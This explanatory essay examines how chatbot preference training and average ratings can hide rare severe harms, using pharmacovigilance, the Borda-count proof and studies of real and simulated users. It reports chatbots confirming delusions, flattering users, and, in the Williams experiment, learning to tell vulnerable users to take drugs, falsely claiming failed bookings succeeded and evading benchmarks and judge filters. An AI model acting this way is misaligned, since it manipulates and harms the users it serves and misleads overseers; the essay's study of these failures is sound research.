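# Finding the rare, severe harms from chatbots that average ratings hide

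## How chatbots learn from ratings, and how drug safety is watched

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies train these models partly on human approval. Paid raters pick the better of two answers, users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers people approved more likely. Most people get more useful answers this way. A small number come to serious harm after using a chatbot, but their ratings barely change the average across all users.

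Severe harm means death, injury, a psychiatric emergency or lasting serious damage to a person's life. A wrong or unpleasant answer does not count. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion, for example by agreeing with a user who believes that strangers are plotting against him. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found that Claude had met elaborate persecution stories with words such as "CONFIRMED". It also found users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. A chatbot can also encourage self-harm, as when it agrees with a user who talks of suicide instead of offering a reason to wait or a number to call. Dependence on a chatbot can cause severe harm too. Some users in the same data asked Claude's permission for basic decisions, including ones about money and physical safety. The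 severe forms appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and transcripts mostly show the potential for harm, not what happened afterwards.

There are three main views on how to deal with rare, severe harms from chatbots. Some people want companies to scan conversations automatically for signs of harm. Others want users, relatives and clinicians to report suspected cases to a body that analyses them as drug regulators do. A third group would focus on design and testing before release, so that fewer cases occur.

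### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI did this to GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but had not been specifically trained to follow instructions. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the team's roughly 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking supplied several pairwise comparisons, up to 36 for nine answers.

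The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because they use such scales inconsistently, and comparison avoids much of this problem.

Raters are slow and cost money, and training needs a verdict on far more answers than they could ever read. The team therefore trained a second model to predict the raters' choices. This is the preference model, also called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The scores have a precise meaning. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

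1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training the preference model adjusts its parameters until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the optimisation step the chatbot answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the chatbot slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds this pushes up the average, across all the prompts, of the following quantity:

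score of the answer − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The second term penalises the chatbot for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a preference model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a chatbot optimised hard enough against it will end up giving answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this effect at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then optimised a chatbot against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score from the model used for training was higher, a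 sign that part of the gain came from that model's quirks.

A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate preference model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that the difference in score between two answers can be rewritten in terms of how probable each answer is under the chatbot and under its starting version. The company can therefore adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, which still come from people choosing between answers.

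Those choices have limits that matter for rare harm. Most of the comparisons behind OpenAI's 2022 model came from a single contractor each, and when contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. They could not see the setting in which someone would use an answer. For a while the team had them mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about later use. Bai and colleagues collected separate data on harmlessness. Their crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery or goading the model into toxic language, and picked the more harmful of two replies. Raters can see that kind of harm in the reply itself, but they cannot know from one exchange what the user did three weeks later.

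Users' ratings come from the people actually exposed, but they are much cruder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's engineers trained a model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. They used it as a reward alongside two others, one for expert-judged helpfulness and one for safety. The data recorded only whether each answer had received the reaction, so an answer that harmed one user would look the same as an answer that left another indifferent if neither user gave a "Love".

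Thumbs ratings are also biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by another Meta team, reports that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up learned both biases. The team decided against using it as a direct reward and kept it as one extra score for ranking candidate answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT did use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward, and the company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please. OpenAI also uses ratings after training, when it tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at aggregate figures, including thumbs, before deciding whether to launch it.

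By 2026 ratings are one signal among several. Companies now write detailed documents on how a model should behave and train models to follow them. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses its principles to critique and revise its own answers during training. Claude also ranks possible answers in light of the constitution, a job that once needed human raters, and Anthropic can use these rankings to train later versions. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that real use includes many rare situations that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover all of them.

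Human judgement still plays a part in training chatbots. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document on testing that accompanies a release, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowdworkers, and Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as central to the training of current models. A chatbot's behaviour in 2026 therefore depends on how much weight a company gives to raters, users, written rules and evaluations by other models. For example, a written rule against feeding delusions can conflict with a user's thumbs-up for a reply that feeds one, and the weights determine which has more influence on the chatbot.

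### Pharmacovigilance

Drug regulators have worked for more than half a century on the similar problem of products that work well for most people but badly injure a few. Pharmacovigilance is the science of detecting, assessing and preventing the harmful effects of medicines, especially after they reach the market.

Modern drug safety monitoring goes back to thalidomide. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors came to prescribe it for morning sickness, although nobody had tested it on pregnant women. Women in 46 countries took it. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities, many with shortened or missing limbs, and there were thousands of miscarriages. Early warnings depended on doctors who happened to notice harm and report it. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence,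 a Scottish general practitioner, who had seen nerve damage in patients on the drug and asked whether thalidomide was the cause. Frances Kelsey, the official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who was holding up the drug's approval, noticed the letter. Doctors did not connect thalidomide with the birth defects until late 1961, when Grünenthal took it off the West German market.

In response, governments tightened the rules for testing drugs before sale and stopped relying on letters to journals to learn of harms. In 1968 the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme with ten member countries, which pooled their doctors' reports. Its database, VigiBase, held more than 10 million reports by 2014. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency also run large databases.

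Better trials alone would not have been enough. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that trials are limited in size, length and scope, and that ethical limits on who can take part make participants unlike the mixed population that later takes the drug. The rule of three is a simple formula for the limit on size.

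Suppose each patient in a trial independently has probability p of a reaction. The chance that none of the n patients has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial with no reactions is good evidence against any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. When the chance is exactly 5%, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the reaction's rate is therefore about 3/n if none of the n patients has a reaction.

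If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size has about a 74% chance of including no cases, and the drug will then go on sale with nothing in its record to suggest a problem.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. A company that runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no severe harm cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would happen 10,000 times a day. The 100 million is a round number for illustration, but it is plausible, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025.

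| Test conversations, all clean | Highest rate still possible (95% bound) | Events a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use and that someone would recognise the harm on seeing it. Short conversations written by employees, with no real user involved, are not a random sample, and testers would not recognise a delusion that builds over several weeks.

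So regulators keep watching for harms after approval, using a standard set of terms. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence after someone has used a product, whether or not the product caused it. A patient who takes a new tablet on Monday and has a heart attack on Thursday has had an adverse event, even if the heart attack would have happened anyway. A report is an account of a suspected adverse event, which for medicines comes from a patient, a health professional or a drug company. Most reports prove little on their own, so analysts look for a signal. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof of cause. Tan and colleagues explain that the common principle is to compare the number of reports that pair a drug with an event against the number expected if the two were unrelated. In disproportionality analysis, the oldest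 family of methods, analysts check whether one harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others.

After a signal appears, clinicians read the individual cases and look for other explanations. Epidemiologists may also turn to records that include people who took the drug and stayed well. The FDA's Sentinel system, for example, draws on health insurance claims. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator acts by requiring a new warning on the label, restricting who may take the drug, or removing it from the market.

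Reports do not show how many people were exposed to a drug, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Fifty reports of liver failure are alarming if 5,000 people took the drug but may be unremarkable if 5 million did. Many events also go unreported, so the true count is higher by an unknown amount. Tan and colleagues add that the people who take a drug, and the people who report on it, differ from everyone else. They conclude that such databases can establish an association between a drug and an event but not that one caused the other. For chatbots, the denominator could be conversations or people. Ten thousand harmful conversations in a day might involve ten thousand people or a much smaller group who return to the same subject every few hours, and a rate per conversation does not distinguish the two.

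Applying drug safety monitoring to AI is called algorithmovigilance, a term the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi coined in 2021. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran summarises a 2024 article that he and three colleagues wrote about AI in healthcare. They propose borrowing five things from drug safety: continued evaluation after approval, incident reporting, standard terms for describing incidents, a procedure for judging whether the system was responsible, and a duty to tell clinicians and patients what has been found. Balendran and his colleagues also acknowledge that drugs and AI systems differ. One difference is that a tablet keeps its formula for years, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, each with new training. A useful report about a chatbot therefore has to record which version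 the person was using, and the company may have replaced that version by the time enough reports have come in to form a signal.

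## How an average rating can hide harm to a few

Companies often choose between two versions of a chatbot by giving each to a sample of users and comparing the average ratings. If the new version seriously harms 2% of its users, its average rating can still be higher than the old version's. The harmed users may dislike the new version but be too few to pull the average down, or they may like it, as a man with a delusion may like a chatbot that agrees with him. A company can find the first kind of harm by studying its ratings more closely, but it can't find the second kind that way, however closely it looks.

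### Outvoted harm and approved harm

Let approval be the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, and suppose that everyone rates equally often and that the old version has an approval of 0.60. The new version is warmer and more agreeable. If the harm is outvoted, 98% of users like the change a little and their approval rises to 0.65, while the harmed 2% hate it and theirs falls to 0. The new average is

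0.98 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.637

The update reduces thumbs-down from 4,000 to 3,630 per 10,000 ratings, even though 200 of those 3,630 come from people it has harmed. If everyone else's approval rose by the same amount, the average would fall only if the update harmed more than 7.7% of users.

If the harm is approved, 98% of users notice no difference and stay at 0.60. The other 2% get the agreement they were hoping for, come to harm through it, and raise their approval to 0.90:

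0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.606

| | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the harmed 2% | Average | Change, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | |
| Outvoted harm | 0.65 | 0 | 0.637 | +5.4 |
| Approved harm | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.606 | +0.9 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000), or about 0.007. With outvoted harm, the average rises by more than five standard errors, so the company would find a clear improvement and launch the update. With approved harm, the average changes by less than one standard error. If the two versions were equally popular, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than a third of such tests. The company would need about 105,000 ratings per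 version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If it did detect the change, it would conclude that users preferred the new version.

Now suppose the company can identify the vulnerable 2% of users and looks at their ratings separately. With only 200 ratings from this group, it can easily detect either a fall from 0.60 to 0 or a rise from 0.60 to 0.90. But the rise makes the vulnerable users look like the people the update has helped most. To find harm that users approve of, the company needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as the conversation text or news of what happened to the person later.

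Some experimental evidence suggests that people approve of advice that leaves them worse off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. After even brief exchanges with a sycophantic model, one that tends to flatter and agree, people were less willing to repair a conflict with someone and more convinced that they were right, yet they trusted the model more. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave chatbot advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

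The evidence for severe harm, as opposed to an unrepaired quarrel or a poor choice, is mostly anecdotal. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for users' well-being, cites press reports of relatives who read the chatbot conversations of people with delusions and found ordinary supportive phrases that those people had taken as confirmation of their delusions.

### What one preference model learns from raters who disagree

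The same problem arises earlier, in training. The comparisons that train a preference model record the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not whether the rater was poor, lonely or ill. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that when hidden context affects people's choices, standard preference training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that it beats a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over all the raters.

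The proof depends on what training does to the scores. At the best fit, the average win rate that the preference model predicts for each answer equals its average win rate in the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates this as

Borda count of answer y = average, over alternatives z, of 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of y − score of z)))

The right-hand side always increases with the score of y, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a preference model that can give any answer any score.

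For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his colleagues go quiet when he walks in, and ask whether they are plotting against him. The chatbot could agree, offer some everyday explanations, or decline to discuss it. Of the people who might send this message, 98% are just grumbling about work and slightly prefer agreement. The other 2% are becoming paranoid, and agreement severely harms them. Suppose for now that they know this and vote accordingly. The values in the table are invented.

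| Answer | Value to the 98% | Value to the 2% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 10 | −200 | 5.8 | 0.98 |
| Explain | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 0.51 |
| Decline | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

"Explain" has the highest average value, but "Agree" wins 98% of its comparisons and gets the highest score. If the 2% also prefer to hear that they are right, "Agree" wins every comparison and its Borda count rises to 1, leaving the preference model with no evidence that anyone was harmed.

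Changing the −200 to −20 makes "Agree" the best answer on average, at 9.4, but every rater still makes the same choices. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so no algorithm could distinguish these two populations using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any method that learns only from such comparisons will, for some population, rank the answers differently than their average values do.

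They also showed that an answer's Borda count is its average rank across raters, on a scale from 0 (the bottom of all possible answers) to 1 (the top). A group that makes up 2% of raters can therefore change an answer's count by at most 0.02, whether the answer annoys them or leads to their deaths. That is enough to decide the outcome only when the majority is close to indifferent. If the majority prefers "Agree" to "Explain" and ranks more than about 2% of all possible answers between them, "Agree" wins however the minority votes.

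Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

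Preference training avoids this problem when differences between raters affect all answers alike, as random noise would, because the ranking by Borda count then matches the ranking by average value. The problem arises when one kind of answer is far worse for some people than for others, as with severe harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could end up serving whoever held the most extreme ones.

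### Later work on the Borda result

"Outvoted" is a slightly loose word here, because the Borda count is not majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so red comes first although most people prefer blue. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the option with the highest total value loses because it is never the best choice for any single query. As the colour example shows, a small group can sometimes get its way under a Borda count, depending on which other answers are compared, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure"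 among the failures to expect, meaning that training smooths away rare but important preferences.

According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), the trained chatbot picks the Borda winner only in a simplified form of training that leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, a chatbot that starts out cautious keeps some of its caution even if raters prefer less of it.

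The example above assumes that people always choose the answer that is better for them, even if they hardly care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead assume that people who are nearly indifferent choose almost at random, while people with strong feelings choose consistently. The data then contain some information about how strongly people feel. If the 98% choose "Agree" over "Explain" only 51% of the time, and the 2% always choose "Explain", then "Agree" wins 0.98 × 0.51 = 49.98% of the comparisons and narrowly loses. At 52%, it wins again. Making the harm ten times worse would not change either result, because the 2% already choose "Explain" every time.

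Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. It depends on β, which here measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility and is different from the β that sets the drift penalty. Without a drift penalty, the distortion of standard preference training is at least about β and at most on the order of β². With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it can be unlimited. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise votes, keeps distortion to about β/2 in both settings. No method can guarantee better than that if each person contributes only one comparison.

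So preference training can fail even at raising the average. But a low distortion would not rule out severe harm to a few users. Gölz and colleagues put each user's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a chatbot gives 98% of users a utility of 1 and harms the other 2% so badly that their utility is 0. Its average is 0.98. If the best possible chatbot would give everyone 1, the distortion is 1.02, close to the perfect value of 1.

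Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a way to spot hidden disagreement. Their preference model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. They tested it on Anthropic's public comparisons, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary preference model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe answer higher for about 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions. The method may help detect harm to people who are outvoted, if enough of them object to widen the range, but not harm to people who approve of the answer that harms them, because their ratings don't create disagreement.

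### An experiment with simulated users

The Borda result applies to a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to the same prompt. A chatbot that can tell its users apart does not have to lower one group's ratings to raise another's. It can get high ratings from both groups by giving most people good advice and telling a vulnerable few what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such a chatbot. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. They then trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs ratings, instead of pairs. KTO makes the good answers more probable and the bad ones less so. The team ran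 it in rounds:

1. The current model talks to a large number of simulated users, each with a different opening situation.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO adjusts the model on these examples, and the new model starts the next round.

There were four environments. In *therapy-talk*, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. In *action-advice*, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time. In *political-questions*, the user asks about a contested topic in a way that reveals their own view.

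At first the simulated users in all four environments were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging substance abuse and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of what users were considering, and agreeing with extreme political views. It had done little of this before training, apart from some flattery on politics and some bad advice in *action-advice*.

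The team then made most of the *therapy-talk* users non-gameable, meaning that they rewarded sound advice. The chatbot received background notes that described these users as independent and the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still treating the others properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank. In one comparison, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks a model trained with 10% gameable users whether a small hit would get him through the week. When the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot, the model tells him to take it. When they describe him as willing to examine his addiction, the same model answers the same message by suggesting exercise or meditation.

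This is approved harm, since the gameable users gave high ratings to the replies that hurt them. The group's small size does not protect it. Once the model can distinguish these users from others, what it learns from their conversations no longer competes with what it learns from everyone else's. The number of such conversations in the training data probably matters more than their share of the total, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of them.

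Standard tests did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The benchmark prompts contained no notes about a gullible user, so they tested how the model treats the other 98%.

The team tried two remedies. One was to mix safety data, which are correctly labeled examples of harmless and harmful answers, into the training set. This reduced the harm only slightly in *therapy-talk*, even when safety data made up 75% of the set. It also improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

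The other remedy was to have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried a simple instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In *therapy-talk* and *political-questions*, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In *booking-assistance*, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The judge often let this through, although the team had told it that users could not see the booking errors.

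### Objections to the experiment

Williams and colleagues used no real people in their study because, they say, training a chatbot on real people's reactions to harmful advice would have been costly and possibly unethical. They add that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice. They expect such a minority because some people like hearing that they are right, some harms appear only long after the rating, and users often cannot check what a chatbot has done. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

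These replies make the effect plausible but don't show how common it is. Simulated people can also differ from real ones in relevant ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with chatbots, real users were less sycophantic than the models, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply and became increasingly so as the conversation went on. Williams and colleagues also call parts of their set-up unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

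The models were also small by current standards. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those too. In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of the environments, leaving out the booking one, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. Larger models showed a smaller gap in *therapy-talk* (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but a larger one in *action-advice* and *political-questions* (+0.81 and +0.72).

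Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal by changing *action-advice* step by step until it resembled *therapy-talk*. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the *therapy-talk* result only when they also gave the model explicit notes on each user's vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Most real users signal vulnerability only subtly, for example by sounding desperate for agreement. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at picking up and exploiting such cues, though they respond more cautiously when told plainly that someone is vulnerable.

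The training method also made a difference. Eshuijs and colleagues used an algorithm that compares five replies to the same prompt, so training can only reinforce replies the model already gives fairly often. Williams and colleagues ran KTO on the extremes from a pool of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could get into the training data if it scored well. Even under the newer set-up, two models without safety training behaved badly in *therapy-talk*, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Safety training therefore gives some protection, but it is hard to know in advance how much. Three of the safety-trained models treated the two groups alike at the start, but one of them ended up exploiting gameable users more than some smaller models did.

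This is only a partial replication. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier and are much smaller than leading commercial systems. Half the population was gameable, so the results cannot show what happens when only 2% is.

A third objection is that the experimenters wrote the vulnerability into the prompt. Williams and colleagues tried several versions without the "gullible" label. In one, users differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit those who liked red, more quickly than it had with the label. They suspect that the word "gullible" makes a model more careful. Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but had no trouble after two. In the hardest version, both groups had identical openings and differed only in the rest of the conversation. The model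 then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

All these variations used an even split of gameable and other users, however, which makes the task much easier. At rates of 75% and 20%, about 79% of the harmful conversations in an evenly split population involve gameable users. If only 2% of users were gameable, the same rates would put that share at 7%. The other 93% would be with people who gave such replies low ratings, and training would probably remove the behaviour. To single out a 2% minority, a model needs a cue that rarely points to the wrong person. One message is unlikely to provide it, but a long conversation might, and so might memory features that carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next.

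Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they rate. Paid raters do too when they hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Paid ratings are therefore more likely to lead to outvoted harm, while training on users' own feedback can also lead to targeted, approved harm.

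### Whether preference training is to blame

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, and point to episodes such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three model families whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every copy, which gave nine comparisons. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a benchmark of how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, SmolLM3's rate fell from 53% to 48% during preference training,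 while OLMo 3's rose from 61% to 64%.

This is good evidence that removing preference training would not remove sycophancy, at least in models of this size (3 to 8 billion parameters). It has less bearing on harm to a small group, because the three benchmarks average over many prompts, and Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to harm 2% of its users without any change in scores of that kind. Yang and colleagues also did not test repeated training on users' own ratings, the method that produced the targeted behaviour. An average rating hides harm that users approve of, whichever stage of training caused it. A chatbot that learned to flatter from its example answers may still get a thumbs-up from the users it harms.

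## Whether ratings hide harm in deployed chatbots

The argument so far rests on arithmetic, proofs and simulated users, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have also published results from real users. In all three cases, people approved of chatbot behaviour that other evidence suggested was bad. None of the companies measured how many users were severely harmed.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

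The update combined several changes, including a reward based on thumbs ratings, fresher data and a different use of memory. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its account does not compare the update with a version that had every change except the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed.

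Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users in its usual A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. Safety evaluations focused on malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and decided to launch.

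The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises New York Times reporting that describes a more definite warning. The version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers put engagement first.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

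OpenAI had acted on aggregate approval that favoured the worse model. But the fault was widespread enough for people to notice. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how ordinary users complained of fawning replies and the company reversed course within days. There would have been no such outcry if only 2% of users had been affected and most of them had enjoyed it.

ChatGPT may already have been causing that less visible kind of harm. In March 2025, weeks before the update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did, and believed it was revealing secrets of the cosmos to them. They were delighted with the chatbot, so their ratings would not have raised concern.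 The rollback may not have helped them either. The Decoder reports that OpenAI went back to the March version, which was also sycophantic, although the newsletter names a version from November 2024.

### Meta's live test

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes three models that differed only in how much their training rewarded answers likely to earn a "Love" reaction. The weight on that reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the models and collected at least a million prompts for each.

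Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. Users leave them on only about 1 message in 1,000, so the larger gain amounts to 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Safety scores also fell, partly because users seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one.

The two models trained on Love reactions became more cheerful. They also said goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the model trained with the higher weight on these reactions, and in one conversation the model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without Love reactions.

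Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People in distress are likely to have such conversations, and a chatbot that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to find out that something is wrong. Meta's engineers showed that training on users' reactions changes how a chatbot behaves in emotional conversations and somewhat lowers other measures of quality, but they did not check whether anyone was worse off.

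### Thumbs ratings of Claude

When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the whole conversation along with the rating. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 of these rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was graded moderate if, for example, Claude had validated a questionable belief, and severe if it had confirmed a delusional one. For actions, the highest grade went to interactions with users who had handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives.

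Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all interactions. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions.

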